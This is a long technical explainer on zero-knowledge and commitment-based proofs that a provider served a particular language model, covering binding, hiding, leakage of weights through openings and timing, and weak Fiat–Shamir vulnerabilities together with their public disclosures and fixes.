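The setup proof also determines which weights an imperfect Reed–Solomon codeword represents. The prover first commits to all the weights in blocks (147 for Qwen3-0.6B). A hash then selects 206 columns of the encoded matrix, and the prover shows that these columns match the encoding of the committed blocks. If 30% or more of the columns were wrong, all 206 selections would miss them with probability at most 0.7²⁰⁶, or about 2⁻¹⁰⁶. If fewer are wrong, only one set of weights fits, because two different codewords of this code agree in at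 most a quarter of their positions. The selected columns must be the same for every block, because with separate selections each block could have its own set of correct columns, and these sets might have no column in common.

For Qwen3-0.6B, Song reports that proving takes about an hour on a consumer graphics card and checking takes about a minute on a CPU. If proving time grows in proportion to the number of weights, a 32-billion-weight model would take more than two days on the same card. That is acceptable once per release, but in the current version the provider must repeat the setup proof whenever it changes a hidden prompt or the key for sampling tokens. The setup proof also can't show that the servers really load the committed bit strings. FlashProve-Next relies on spot checks of individual responses for that.

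### Whose weights they are

Weights that pass every range check may still belong to a cheaper model. Gong, Liu and Li (2026) found in *Hollow-LLM Attack* that a proof can be valid when the weights are trivial, so a valid proof for a large network does not show that the provider did the computation such a network normally requires. The client needs some link between the commitment and the model it thinks it is paying for.

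The best link between a commitment and a known model is an open checkpoint, the file of trained weights that a developer publishes. For Solberg's system, anyone can convert the checkpoint to integers with a public program and then recompute the commitment. The conversion requires the program's random seed and the calibration text from which the program chooses the scaling factors. For Qwen2.5-32B, it takes less than four minutes on one GPU. The client also has to verify a second digest, which covers the lookup tables and other constants outside the weights, because a provider who chose those could change the model without changing the weights.

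This method doesn't require trusting anyone, but the conversion program uses floating-point arithmetic, so different hardware may occasionally round a tie differently. One changed weight changes the whole commitment, so the client would see a mismatch that looks like fraud. If the developer also publishes the converted integers, anyone can recompute the commitment exactly and then compare the integers with the checkpoint one by one.

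If the weights are secret, someone the client trusts can inspect them for it. Liang and colleagues give this job to a registrar. The publisher submits the architecture and the weights, and the registrar checks the structure and the size of the numbers, recomputes all the commitments and signs the registration only if they match. Their own models are public, so they don't deal with secrecy. A provider of a closed model would have to trust the registrar not to leak its weights, and clients would have to trust it not to sign a false registration. The registrar also needs something to compare the weights with to identify the model. If the provider has never shown the model to anyone else, the registrar can confirm its size and format but has to rely on the provider for its name.

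Clients may care more about how well a model performs than about its name. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) ties a commitment to benchmark results. Earlier papers had suggested proving a model's accuracy, but South, Camuto and colleagues describe their work as the first end-to-end demonstration for models in general. The provider runs its model on a test set and publishes a proof for each answer, or a single proof for the total score, together with a hash of the weights. A user who later doubts an answer can demand a proof that it came from weights with the same hash.

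This keeps the weights secret and needs no registrar, but the provider has to prove the model's output on every test item. South and colleagues used small models, such as classifiers for handwritten digits and a very small language model. More seriously, the provider can see a public test set before it commits. It could train a low-compute model on the test questions, and the proof of that model's excellent score would still be valid.

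Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, prevent this by changing the order of events:

1. An auditor chooses what to measure, for example how well the model predicts the next token, and a range of acceptable results.
2. The provider commits to its weights.
3. The auditor reveals the test texts.
4. The provider proves the result that the committed weights achieve on these texts.

The client now has to trust the auditor to pick texts that the provider cannot predict and to keep them secret until the commitment exists. Even then, the proof covers only the chosen texts, and a model that does well on them could behave differently on others. The reported proving times, 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, are also less reliable than they look, because Liang, Guo and colleagues measured the main operations separately on synthetic inputs and added up the times.

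This protocol proves nothing about how the provider obtained the weights, although the paper's full title refers to a "proof of training". A true proof of training shows that the weights came from running a stated algorithm on a committed dataset. In a comparison by Liang, Guo and colleagues, the 2023 protocol of Garg and colleagues handles a logistic regression with about a thousand weights. Kaizen, a 2024 system, takes 882 seconds for each training step of an image classifier with ten million weights. At that rate, 100,000 steps would take almost three years. The client would also have to find out whether the committed dataset is the one the provider describes, which is the original problem with data in place of weights.

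For an open model, recomputing the commitment is the best of these methods. For a closed model, a client can realistically hope to learn that it is using the same weights a particular auditor tested.

### The integer model and the served model

Even a correct link may be to a model that the provider doesn't normally serve. The registrar in Liang and colleagues' protocol signs the integer version but doesn't claim that it behaves like the floating-point original. Recomputing a commitment likewise shows that the integers came from the checkpoint, but not how much the conversion changed the model's behaviour.

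Solberg measured how integer versions of models differ from the originals. The integer version of Qwen2.5-32B has 8.3% higher perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Two common 8-bit formats raise perplexity by only 0.7% and 1.6%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the integer version scores 81.8%, compared with 83.2% for the original. The style of the answers can change too. On 1,319 school mathematics problems, the integer version of Qwen3-32B began 527 answers by reasoning step by step, compared with 92 for the original. Test results for the original, including safety tests, therefore do not automatically apply to the version in the proof.

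A provider cannot avoid the difference by serving the original and proving the integer version. The two versions of Qwen2.5-32B agree on 86.3% of tokens, so if the disagreements were independent, a 20-token answer would be the same in both only about 5% of the time. The real figure is probably higher, because a model's own text is usually easier to predict than the test set. Even so, many of an honest provider's answers would have no valid proof. The gap is smaller for Anthropic's FlashProve, whose integer model disagrees with the 16-bit original at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions on two sets of text, according to Solberg.

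More precise integers would reduce the difference, but they run into the limit set by p. Solberg traced about a third of the perplexity gap in Qwen2.5-32B to the 8-bit queries and keys, the numbers that determine how strongly tokens attend to one another. With 12 bits, the scores computed from them could reach 2³⁰, but his exponential table has only 2²³ entries, so the proof would need an extra rounding step for every score. He estimates that this would multiply proving time by 1.3 for 4,096 tokens and by 1.7 for 16,384.

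Song's spot checks avoid the conversion. For each sampled step, the proof computes a reference result from the inputs the server actually used and accepts the server's output if it lies within a published rounding tolerance. Using the server's own values for each check keeps rounding errors from building up from step to step. In tests on five models, these tolerances rejected none of about 3.8 million honest computations. But at the default threshold, a provider can get just under half of the computation wrong in every response and still pass.

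## Hiding: keeping the weights secret

A provider with a closed model wants its commitment to reveal nothing about the weights. Binding doesn't guarantee this, because publishing the weights themselves as the commitment would be perfectly binding but would give everyone the model.

### The hiding game

Like binding, hiding has a definition in the form of a game. The attacker receives the public key ck and chooses two sets of weights of the same size, W₀ and W₁. A challenger tosses a fair coin to get b = 0 or b = 1, draws fresh randomness s, and returns

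C = Com(ck, W_b; s).

The attacker then guesses b. The attacker's advantage is |2 · Pr[correct guess] − 1|, which is 0 for an attacker who ignores C and 1 for one who is always right. The attacker chooses both sets of weights because a good commitment should hide even the answer to a yes-or-no question the attacker already has in mind.

A commitment is perfectly hiding if every attacker has advantage 0, whatever its computing power. C then has exactly the same distribution for all weights. A commitment is statistically hiding if every attacker's advantage is tiny but not necessarily zero, even with unlimited computing power. For example, software may draw its randomness by reducing a random 384-bit number modulo a 255-bit prime. Some results then come up slightly more often than others, which gives an attacker an advantage below 2⁻¹²⁸. A commitment is computationally hiding if only efficient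 attackers are guaranteed to have a negligible advantage.

No commitment can be both perfectly hiding and perfectly binding. Suppose a scheme is perfectly hiding, and let C be a commitment to weights W with randomness s. Commitments to any other weights W′ have the same distribution as commitments to W, so there is some s′ with Com(ck, W′; s′) = C. A forger with unlimited time can find s′ by trying every value and then open C as either W or W′, so the scheme isn't perfectly binding.

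The argument also works for statistical hiding. If the distributions of commitments to W and W′ differ by at most δ, a commitment to W has an opening to W′ with probability at least 1 − δ. Losing perfect binding matters little for inference proofs, since a commitment shorter than the weights can't be perfectly binding anyway.

### Testing a guess

If a commitment uses no secret randomness, an attacker can always win the hiding game by computing Com(ck, W₀) and Com(ck, W₁) and checking which one equals C. In practice, anyone with a guess about the weights can check whether it is correct.

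Suppose an attacker knows all but eight of the 4-bit weights in a row. Each unknown weight has 16 possible values, so there are 16⁸ = 2³², or about 4.3 billion, candidate rows. The attacker commits to each one and compares the result with the published commitment. At a million guesses per second, this takes at most 72 minutes.

The search is far shorter for a Pedersen commitment without a blinder. The attacker divides out the known weights, which leaves a product of eight unknown powers. They then list all 2¹⁶ possible products of the first four, divide the target by each of the 2¹⁶ possible products of the last four, and look for each result in the list. This finds all eight weights in about 131,000 steps. The shortcut uses the homomorphic property that lets a verifier compute a commitment to r·W. Hash functions don't have this property, so an attacker on a hashed row would need the full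 2³² guesses.

An attacker who knows nothing about the weights cannot guess them, because a row of 5,120 unknown 4-bit weights has 2²⁰⁴⁸⁰ possible values. Guessing works when the provider started from public weights. For example, if a provider sells an open model under a new name, an attacker who converts the open model's weights to integers in the same way can identify it with a single guess. If each row has its own commitment, anyone can compare two releases and see which rows the provider changed.

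The audit protocol zkLLMPoT commits to each row of weights separately and adds a blinder to every row. Liang and colleagues add it because quantization leaves relatively few plausible values for a row. If the commitments had no blinders, the auditor could commit to a guessed row and see whether the result matched the published value. Hidden prompts, which Song includes in the provider's commitment, are even easier to guess than weights, especially if a client has already extracted most of the text from the model.

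### Blinders and salts

In a Pedersen commitment, the blinder s adds a factor hˢ. In the seven-element group from the binding example, the rows (2, 3) and (1, 5) had the commitments 25 and 24. With h = 24, they become

25 · 24ˢ and 24 · 24ˢ.

As s runs from 0 to 6, each expression takes every value in the group exactly once. An observer who sees the commitment 20 can't tell whether it commits to (2, 3) with s = 1 or (1, 5) with s = 2. Every other row also fits for some s, so the commitment is perfectly hiding. Both openings exist, as the impossibility proof requires, so in a large group the commitment is binding only because nobody can compute the second one.

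Each row needs its own random blinder. If two rows shared one, dividing one commitment by the other would cancel it and leave an unblinded commitment to the difference between the rows. The verifier can still combine the row commitments, because the blinders combine in the same way as the rows. For r = (3, 2), it gets a commitment to u = r·W with the blinder 3s₁ + 2s₂, where s₁ and s₂ are the blinders of the two rows.

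Merkle trees need salts, which are random strings that the prover hashes together with the data. Without them, even an honest opening helps an attacker, because the path to the root includes the hashes of neighbouring leaves that the prover did not open. An attacker can test guesses against those hashes. In the tree that Song uses for the recorded computation, the leaf at position a is

H(tag, a, saltₐ, vₐ),

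where vₐ is the data and the tag separates leaf hashes from other uses of H. With a 256-bit salt, the attacker would have to guess the salt as well. Every leaf needs a different salt, since opening a leaf reveals its salt. A cheating provider can also vary the salts when it retries a proof.

A salted hash is hiding only if the hash function reveals nothing about its input, and collision resistance doesn't guarantee that. If a collision-resistant function were changed to append the first bit of its input to its output, it would still be collision-resistant, but it would leak that bit.

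| Commitment | Hiding | Binding |
|---|---|---|
| Pedersen, KZG or Merkle tree without secret randomness | none | computational |
| Pedersen with a blinder | perfect | computational |
| KZG with a random second polynomial as blinder | perfect | computational |
| Merkle tree with salted leaves | computational | computational |
| ElGamal encryption of every weight | computational | perfect |

The last row shows the opposite choice. Encrypting every weight under a public key makes the commitment perfectly binding, but the commitment is longer than the weights, and anyone who breaks the encryption can recover the weights.

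Hiding usually has to last longer than binding. A forged opening is useful only while clients still accept the commitment, but an attacker can store a commitment today and try to extract the weights years later. A large quantum computer would break the binding of Pedersen commitments and make old encrypted weights readable, but it would reveal nothing about the weights behind an old Pedersen commitment with a properly chosen blinder.

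Hiding depends on the provider's own software, because a client can't tell whether blinders and salts are random. If the random number generator is faulty, every proof might still verify while the weights leak. Anthropic's FlashProve team used the proof assistant Lean to prove properties of the protocol, including zero knowledge. But the program that makes the proofs has not been formally verified, according to Help Net Security, so a provider has to audit that code by conventional means.

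### What openings reveal

A hiding commitment protects the weights until the prover starts to open it. In the two-by-two example, the prover sends u = r·W in every proof. For r = (3, 2), this is (1, 5), and for r = (1, 1), it is (3, 1). The first column of W therefore satisfies

3a + 2b = 1 and a + b = 3,

so a = 2 and b = 1. The other column follows in the same way, and two proofs have revealed the whole matrix, however well the blinder hid it.

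Liang and colleagues avoid sending u. The verifier computes a blinded commitment to it, and the prover uses an inner-product argument to show that the hidden u gives the claimed value at the random point. This also shortens the opening. A random mask hides the polynomials the prover sends during sumcheck, and requires one extra committed polynomial per argument.

The claimed value still needs protection. It is a fingerprint of the weights, so an auditor who has it can test guesses without using the commitment. Because the fingerprint is linear in the weights, the shortcut with two lists of 2¹⁶ entries also works. Liang and colleagues argue that an opening reveals nothing about the weights because the auditor could reconstruct everything it sees there from the random point and the value. That doesn't follow, because the value itself depends on the weights. In the protocol they describe, the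 auditor compares such values directly. To be zero-knowledge, the protocol would also have to mask these values or keep them inside commitments.

Proofs based on Merkle trees leak through the symbols the verifier asks to see. In the example code, the row (2, 3) became the codeword (5, 6, 1, 3), and any two of these symbols determine the line 2 + 3X. A salt doesn't help, since the prover has to reveal it along with the symbol.

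### How many proofs reveal a model

Solberg estimates how long closed weights would stay secret in his system, Sable, which is not zero-knowledge. The codeword for a column of 2²³ weights fills 2²² leaves, and each proof opens 153 of them at random. Any half of the codeword's symbols determines the column, so an attacker needs 2²¹ leaves, which would take about 13,700 proofs if no leaf were opened twice.

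Repeated leaves raise this number. After T proofs, the expected fraction of leaves that the attacker has seen is

1 − e^(−153T/2²²).

Setting this to one half gives T = 2²² · ln 2 / 153, or about 19,000 proofs. Each proof opens every column at the same positions, so the attacker recovers all the weights at about the same time. On the graphics card that Solberg used, proving 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B takes 92.5 seconds. One card running continuously would produce enough proofs to reveal the weights in about 20 days.

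This figure isn't a safe limit, because it assumes an attacker who knows nothing about the weights and uses only linear algebra. An opened symbol contains about 31 bits of information and a weight only 8, so about 3,800 proofs are enough in principle to determine the weights, although nobody knows an efficient way to extract them from so few symbols. But one proof reveals 612 symbols per column, so an attacker who already knows all but a few hundred weights in a column can usually solve for the rest after a single proof.

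The proof also opens values from the computation, which depend on the prompt. If a provider batched requests from different clients, each client could learn about the others' prompts.

The standard repair for the columns is to add random values before encoding them. In the example, the prover could draw a random a and encode

f(X) = 2 + 3X + aX².

One opened symbol, such as f(1) = 5 + a, is then uniformly random and says nothing about the row. A second one, f(2) = 1 + 4a, lets an attacker cancel a and obtain one equation about the weights:

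4f(1) − f(2) = 5, which means 3w₀ + 2w₁ = 5,

where w₀ and w₁ are the two entries of the row. In general, t random values per column protect t opened symbols, and further openings begin to leak.

Solberg writes that a zero-knowledge version would also need salts for the leaves and masks for the messages in the sumcheck and GKR protocols, and that the prover could send lookup totals only per batch. Each method is standard, but he notes that combining them with a prover that processes the model in pieces requires a separate analysis.

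Such a repair might add little proving time. Dalal's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that VEIL, a compiler announced by the company Succinct, adds zero knowledge to hash-based proof systems of the same general kind for about 3% more proving time. When Dalal wrote, nobody had peer-reviewed the thirty pages of new cryptographic arguments behind VEIL. Succinct used Claude to formalise the main theorems in Lean, which gives evidence that they follow from their assumptions but is no substitute for peer review. No one has shown that the 3% figure would hold for Sable.

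### Limits on a hiding commitment

FlashProve's commitment hides the weights but can serve only a limited number of proofs. Solberg gives the limit as 688,127 batches. FlashProve proves up to 24 requests in a batch, so one commitment can serve

688,127 · 24 = 16,515,048 requests,

which matches the figure of roughly 16 million that Help Net Security reports. Solberg doesn't derive the number of batches. The probable explanation is that the setup creates a fixed supply of randomness and every batch uses some of it, as in the example with a. If so, the provider must count batches rather than requests. A provider that always proved requests one at a time would reach the limit after 688,127 of them.

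The limit adds little computing time. At 110 tokens per second, a single H100 graphics card would need almost five years to prove 16.5 million requests of 1,024 tokens each. A provider with a thousand such cards would reach the limit in less than two days, but would then only need to repeat the 39-minute setup. Exceeding the limit would put the secrecy of the weights at risk, but it wouldn't make false proofs easier to produce.

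The new commitment creates a harder problem for clients, who have to download another 6.5 MB and can't tell whether it contains the same weights, because a hiding commitment with fresh randomness looks unrelated to the old one. If an auditor has tested the model behind the old commitment, the provider has to prove that both commitments contain the same weights or ask the auditor to check again. Otherwise, the provider could swap the model at any renewal.

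Song claims that FlashProve-Next has no such limit, because the verifier never sees any symbols from the weight commitment. The prover opens the required columns inside the proof. The opened symbols are part of the witness, and the proof shows only that they match the published commitment and that the computation used them correctly. Each proof has its own masks, so it doesn't use up any randomness from the setup. The tradeoff is that the prover has to prove checks that a verifier would otherwise carry out on opened values.

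The number of proofs a provider can safely release still depends on how well each proof hides its witness. If one proof gives an attacker an advantage of at most δ, then N proofs give at most Nδ. With δ = 2⁻¹⁰⁰, a trillion proofs would give an advantage of at most about 2⁻⁶⁰, which is negligible. But zero knowledge has to hold for the version of the prover that the provider runs. Song reports that a faster version proves a response from Qwen3-0.6B in 450 seconds of GPU time, but lists the proof of zero knowledge for that version as an open problem.

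### Commitments that anyone can recompute

No commitment can suit both open and closed models. Clients of an open model rely on being able to recompute C from the weights, but an attacker could also recompute C to confirm a guess about a closed model's weights.

Solberg's plain Merkle root suits open models, and it can be used for any number of proofs because the weights are already public. A hiding commitment would be inconvenient for these models because a client who has downloaded the correct weights couldn't recompute it without the blinders or salts.

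A provider that later releases a closed model can publish the secret randomness s together with the weights W, and anyone can then check that the released weights are the ones it had been using. An auditor who inspects a closed model for clients also needs both s and W, and has to keep both secret, because even a thief who gets only s can test guesses about the weights.

A provider can't make a published deterministic commitment hiding by adding a blinder later, because an attacker can keep the old value and test guesses against it. A provider that may want to keep a model closed therefore needs a hiding commitment from the start.

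### What stays visible

Hiding the weights doesn't hide the model's architecture. FlashProve conceals only the weights, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). A client can learn the number and size of the layers, which many providers treat as trade secrets. Song aims to conceal the depth, the width, any expert structure and the number format, and to reveal only a public profile of maximum sizes. The current version still fixes the coarse dimensions of dense models (those that use all their weights for every token) and leaves hiding the type of architecture for later.

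The time it takes to make a proof can also leak information, because the formal definition of zero knowledge covers the content of the messages but not their timing. Infobae reports that Anthropic acknowledges this risk for the weights but left it out of the present version. The prover in zkLLMPoT can skip the zeros that pad a table, which is harmless because their positions are public. A prover that also skipped zero weights would finish sooner for a model with more of them. In a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its weights for each token, timing could also reveal how many different experts a prompt activated.

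A provider can prevent this by making every proof take the same time or by delaying delivery until a fixed deadline. Both methods waste time on easy requests. Song requires that a proof's size, arrival time and queueing delay not depend on secrets, and that one request in a batch reveal nothing about the others.

Failed proofs can also leak information. Solberg's integer model is undefined if certain intermediate values leave their permitted range, and an honest prover then has to abort. He found no such case in 3.45 million tokens of real text or in 160 adversarial sequences. If an attacker found one for a closed model, the failure would reveal that a hidden value had crossed a known bound. The client of a closed model also can't tell an honest abort from a refusal, whereas with an open model it can confirm the failure by running the model itself.

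Even rare failures can distinguish two models. Suppose one candidate fails on 1 in 1,000 prompts of a certain kind and the other never does. If the provider uses the first, 5,000 such prompts will produce at least one failure with probability 99.3%. Song sets a target for honest providers of at most one failure in about a million responses. A very persistent attacker could still use the remaining failures to distinguish models, unless they have causes unrelated to the weights, such as a server outage.

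## The Fiat–Shamir transformation

A commitment fixes the weights, but a proof of inference also needs challenges that the provider can't predict. In an interactive proof, the client draws each challenge at random after receiving the provider's previous message. The proof convinces only that client, because the client and provider could have agreed on the challenges in advance.

In the two-by-two example, they could agree on r = (3, 2), which lets the false output (0, 3) pass. An auditor who later reads a record of this exchange can't tell it from an honest one.

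Interaction is also slow. Solberg counts about half a million challenges in a proof for 4,096 tokens. If each needed its own 50-millisecond round trip, the exchange would take about seven hours, and the provider would have to repeat it for every new client.

Fiat and Shamir's *How to Prove Yourself* (1986) starts from a protocol in which a smart card proves its identity by answering random questions from a card reader. They turned this into a signature scheme by having the signer hash the document together with its opening messages and use the output bits as the questions, so the verifier no longer has to supply randomness. Anyone can recompute the hash and so check the signature. The signer can't choose the questions, provided that the hash function behaves like a random function.

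### The algorithm

The same idea works for a protocol with many rounds. Let st be the statement and m₁, m₂, … the prover's messages. Both sides keep a transcript, which in practice is a short running hash state. Absorbing a value means hashing it into this state.

1. The prover starts the transcript with the protocol's name and version and the statement.
2. It computes its first message and absorbs it.
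3. It derives a challenge from the state, uses the challenge to compute the next message, absorbs that message, and continues in this way to the end.
4. It publishes the messages as the proof.
5. The verifier starts its own transcript from its own copy of the statement, absorbs the messages in the same order, recomputes every challenge and carries out the usual checks.

The i-th challenge is therefore

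cᵢ = H(st, m₁, …, mᵢ).

In the matrix example, the output y is part of the statement st, so the first challenge r is computed by hashing st. Suppose that hashing C, x = (4, 6) and y = (5, 6) gives r = (3, 2). The prover sends u = (1, 5). The verifier recomputes r, finds that r·y and u·x are both 6, and checks u against the commitment. If the provider claims y = (6, 4) instead, the hash input changes and gives a new random-looking r, which lets the false claim through with probability 1/7.

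In step 5, the verifier must not copy the statement from the proof file, for the same reason that it takes C from a registry.

In Solberg's system, the prover absorbs the Merkle hashes for the weights and all intermediate values, along with the counts for the lookup tables, before it derives the challenges that test the lookups. It then works backwards through the layers, absorbing each sumcheck message before deriving the next challenge. It derives the positions of the 153 Merkle queries last. It doesn't absorb the symbols it opens at those positions, which is safe because it derives no further challenges.

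The bits a hash returns must be converted to a field element before they can serve as a challenge. Solberg cuts the output into 31-bit numbers and discards any that are p or greater, about one in 128. Reducing them modulo p instead would make about 16.8 million of the field's 2.1 billion elements twice as likely as the rest.

### What the hash must cover

Trail of Bits' *Coordinated disclosure of vulnerabilities affecting Girault, Bulletproofs, and PlonK* (2022) gives a rule of thumb: hash every public value in the statement and every public value that the prover computes along the way. For a proof of inference, this means:

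| Value | What a cheating provider might do if the hash omits it |
|---|---|
| Protocol name and version | present a proof made for a version with weaker checks |
| Architecture and constants | choose scaling factors or table entries to suit the challenges |
| Weight commitment | choose weights to suit the challenges |
| Prompt | attach an old proof to a different prompt |
| Output | solve for a false output |
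| Decoding rule | attach the proof to a different temperature or stopping rule |
| Client nonce | attach an old proof to a new request |
| Each prover message, before the challenge that tests it | solve for a message that makes a false claim pass |

Solberg's transcript starts with a protocol tag, the whole statement and the digest of the model's configuration and constants.

Omitting one of these entries can be harmless when the statement is fixed before the prover starts, but fatal when the prover computes the statement and the proof together. *Weak Fiat-Shamir Attacks on Modern Proof Systems* (Dao, Grubbs and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes these two cases. The first includes a client who writes the prompt, draws the nonce and takes C from a registry, so that the provider chooses only the output.

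But a provider of a closed model can prepare a proof before it publishes C. Suppose it knows that r will be (3, 2) whatever C is. It can then commit to a matrix W with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), whose true output for x = (4, 6) is (4, 0), and claim that the output is y = (6, 4). The check passes because r·y = 26 and r·W·x = 12 are both 5 modulo 7. The commitment is binding and the provider opens it honestly, yet the claimed output is false. Similarly, someone who shows a proof to a third party may have chosen the prompt. Hashing the whole statement adds almost no work to a proof of 134.8 MiB, so there is no good reason to decide case by case which parts to hash.

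A proof that consists of several smaller proofs needs a complete transcript for each. Wang (2026), in *NanoZK*, proves every layer of a model separately. The public inputs of each layer's proof include the root hash of the weights and two values that link it to its neighbours. The link after layer ℓ is

c_ℓ = H(c_{ℓ−1}, B_ℓ, ℓ),

where B_ℓ is a commitment to the layer's output. Including the layer number and the previous link ties each proof to one position in one response, but only if that proof's own challenges depend on the links.

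### Encoding and domain separation

A hash function takes a string of bytes, so both sides need an exact rule for writing the transcript as bytes. The rule must never give two different transcripts the same string. Joining the values end to end fails this requirement, because the prompt (4, 6) followed by the output (5, 6) gives the same sequence, 4, 6, 5, 6, as the prompt (4, 6, 5) followed by the output (6). A provider could then move tokens between the prompt and the output without changing any challenge.

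Padding can cause the same problem. If a hash function takes four numbers at a time and the program fills empty places with zeros, the messages (5, 6) and (5, 6, 0) both become (5, 6, 0, 0). Solberg puts the length in bytes before each message and includes the length of the final block in the last call to the hash function. A similar error occurred in Plonky3, a widely used toolkit for building proof systems. According to Vulners' *EUVD-2026-36119* (2026), an attacker could construct different transcripts with identical challenges, and the maintainers fixed this in versions 0.4.3 and 0.5.3.

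The opposite mistake is to allow two encodings of one value. In F₇, the numbers 5 and 12 represent the same element, but they have different bytes and therefore different hashes. If the verifier accepted both, a prover could get new challenges without changing any field element. Solberg's verifier rejects any field element encoded as a number that is not below p.

Domain separation means giving each use of a hash function its own label, so that an output computed for one purpose can't be used for another. Solberg uses BLAKE3 for Merkle trees, for the transcript and for the random numbers that select output tokens. In the transcript, the calls that produce challenges set flags that the calls that absorb messages never set, so absorbing a message can't be the same hash call as producing a challenge.

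The transcript also uses BLAKE3 in a sequential mode that Solberg designed, because the standard tree mode would need several hashing steps per challenge instead of one. He argues that known results on iterated hash functions cover this mode. That seems right, but an auditor has to check the mode separately, since it isn't part of the BLAKE3 standard.

### Solving for a false output

Cryptographers call the transformation "weak" when the hash omits the statement or part of it. In the matrix example, suppose the program hashes only C and x and gets r = (3, 2). The provider now knows r before it chooses y. The honest u gives u·x = 6, so the provider needs only

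3y₁ + 2y₂ = 6.

The solutions in F₇ are (0, 3), (1, 5), (2, 0), (3, 2), (4, 4), (5, 6) and (6, 1), and all except (5, 6) are false outputs. The provider can pick any first entry and solve for the second.

With a field of 2¹²⁴ elements and a correct transcript, a false output passes this check with probability 2⁻¹²⁴. If the hash omits y, the provider can make a false output pass with certainty, however large the field is, and can freely choose n − 1 of the output's n entries.

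A language model's output must consist of valid tokens, which restricts the solutions. The forger might have to fill part of the reply with whatever tokens solve the equation. A human reader would probably notice the gibberish, but would see no such sign of forgery in a classifier's scores.

Omitting one of the prover's messages is worse, because the forger can then keep any false output. Suppose the program hashes y correctly, the provider claims (6, 4), and the challenge is again r = (3, 2). To pass the first check, the provider needs a u with 4u₀ + 6u₁ = 5, which the honest (1, 5) doesn't satisfy. The verifier tests whether u comes from the committed weights by comparing fingerprints at a second challenge β. At β = 2, the correct fingerprint is 1 + 2 · 5 = 4.

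If the hash for β includes u, the provider has to commit itself to a false u before it learns β. If the hash omits u, the provider can solve

4u₀ + 6u₁ = 5 and u₀ + 2u₁ = 4,

which gives u = (0, 2). Both checks pass. For a language model, this would mean a fluent, false reply with a valid proof.

### From a voting system to modern provers

Bernhard, Pereira and Warinschi compared weak and strong Fiat–Shamir in *How Not to Prove Yourself* (2012). They showed that Helios, an online voting system, used the weak form and that malicious participants could, under plausible conditions, tamper with an election result. Nguyen, Ho and Biryukov identify the omission of the public statement from the hash input as the root cause of such errors in more recent proof systems too.

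The simplest case is Schnorr's protocol, which proves knowledge of a secret exponent w with X = gʷ. The prover sends a group element A, receives a challenge c and answers with a number z. The verifier checks that

g^z = A · X^c.

If c is the hash of A alone, a forger can choose A and z at random and then compute

X = (g^z / A)^{1/c}.

This gives a valid proof of knowledge for an exponent that the forger doesn't know. The statement "there is a w with X = gʷ" is true for every X in the group, so this attack breaks only knowledge soundness, which proofs of inference depend on.

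Ten years after the Helios paper, Trail of Bits disclosed the same kind of error, which it named Frozen Heart, in seven software repositories. Four of the maintainers had published fixes by 12 April 2022, and ING Bank had deleted its repository. Trail of Bits couldn't reach the other two. The error in implementations of Bulletproofs, a proof system often used for range checks, came from the original research paper, which recommended an insecure hash. The paper was corrected after the disclosure.

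Dao, Miller and colleagues (2023) examined more than 75 implementations of modern proof systems and found that 36 of them, across 12 different systems, were vulnerable because they used weak Fiat–Shamir.

In two cases, an attacker could have created unlimited amounts of a cryptocurrency. Dao and colleagues describe a forged transaction on Dusk Network worth a trillion coins. Each transaction contains a random-looking number that marks a coin as spent, and the forger could choose whatever number solved the equation. A statement about an inference could have the same weakness if it contained a field that the provider chooses and nobody reads. The Dusk error affected a test network and put no users' money at risk. The other currency, Incognito, had been running its main network since November 2019 when the researchers reported the error in April 2023.

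### Disclosures in 2025 and 2026

The error is still common. OtterSec's *Unfaithful Claims* (2026) reports it in six general-purpose proof systems, most of them zero-knowledge virtual machines (zkVMs), which prove that an arbitrary program ran correctly. An attacker could have used the error to "prove" a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem.

| System | Values missing from the transcript | Equations a forger has to solve | Fixed |
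|---|---|---|---|
| Jolt | claimed totals for sumchecks | small linear system | 3 October 2025 |
| Nexus | lookup totals for each component | small linear system | 24 October 2025 |
| Cairo-M | program inputs and outputs, final machine state | system of equations with fractions | 31 October 2025 |
| Binius64 | public inputs and outputs | linear equation in bits | 29 December 2025 |
| Expander | public inputs | linear equation | 21 January 2026 |
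| Ceno | totals for memory and lookups | one quadratic equation | 5 March 2026 |

The attack on Jolt resembles the example with the false u = (0, 2). Jolt's verifier uses random coefficients to combine many claimed totals into one, but the program derived the coefficients without hashing the totals. The final check is linear in these totals, so a forger could adjust a few of them to make it pass.

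Binius64 shows that restricting the outputs to small values may not prevent an attack. Its public values are single bits, and its verifier's 128-bit comparison amounts to 128 linear equations in those bits. With 512 public bits, for example, at least 2³⁸⁴ combinations of inputs and outputs would satisfy the equations, and ordinary linear algebra finds them.

Other recent errors involve messages sent late in a protocol. *The Lie in the Sponge* (CVE Reports, 2026) reports that a zkVM called Triton VM did not hash a polynomial from its proximity test or a value for the size of the computation. The folding example shows why such a polynomial must be hashed. In the mixed string (5, 6, 4, 5), one pair folded to 6 and the other to 3, and the prover had to send one constant before it knew which pair the verifier would open. If the hash that selects the pair omits this constant, the prover can find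 out which pair is selected and then send the constant that matches.

Singh (2026) found in *Breaking LeanMultisig zkVM Shamir (Part 1)* that a prover could reuse an old LeanMultisig proof with a different public input. In an audit of ZKsync's Airbender, Veridise (2026) found that one of the verifiers bound external challenges to the transcript for only one family of circuits.

These systems are general provers, but inference provers use many of the same components. Sable relies on sumcheck, GKR and the same kind of lookup totals that Nexus left out. Solberg specifies that its transcript absorbs every prover message before the challenges that test it. EZKL, which turns neural networks into circuits and proves their outputs, uses the Halo2 proof system, according to Kudelski Security. Trail of Bits' *Zkonduit EZKL* (March 2025) records an eleven-week security review. A client who relies on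 such an audit should check which version of the code it covered, since a later change can remove a value from the hash without any visible effect.

OtterSec gives several reasons why developers keep making this mistake. Research papers usually describe the interactive protocol and mention Fiat–Shamir only in passing. In a program with several layers, each layer's developer may assume that another layer hashes a given value. Developers also want to hash as little as possible to save time. Solberg, for example, moved the transcript onto the graphics card because it was slowing down every round, which cut each transcript step from 25.9 to 8.8 microseconds.

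### After a fix

OtterSec found that one or two lines of code were enough to fix each of the six systems. Most teams took less than a week, but the fix for Ceno took about four months.

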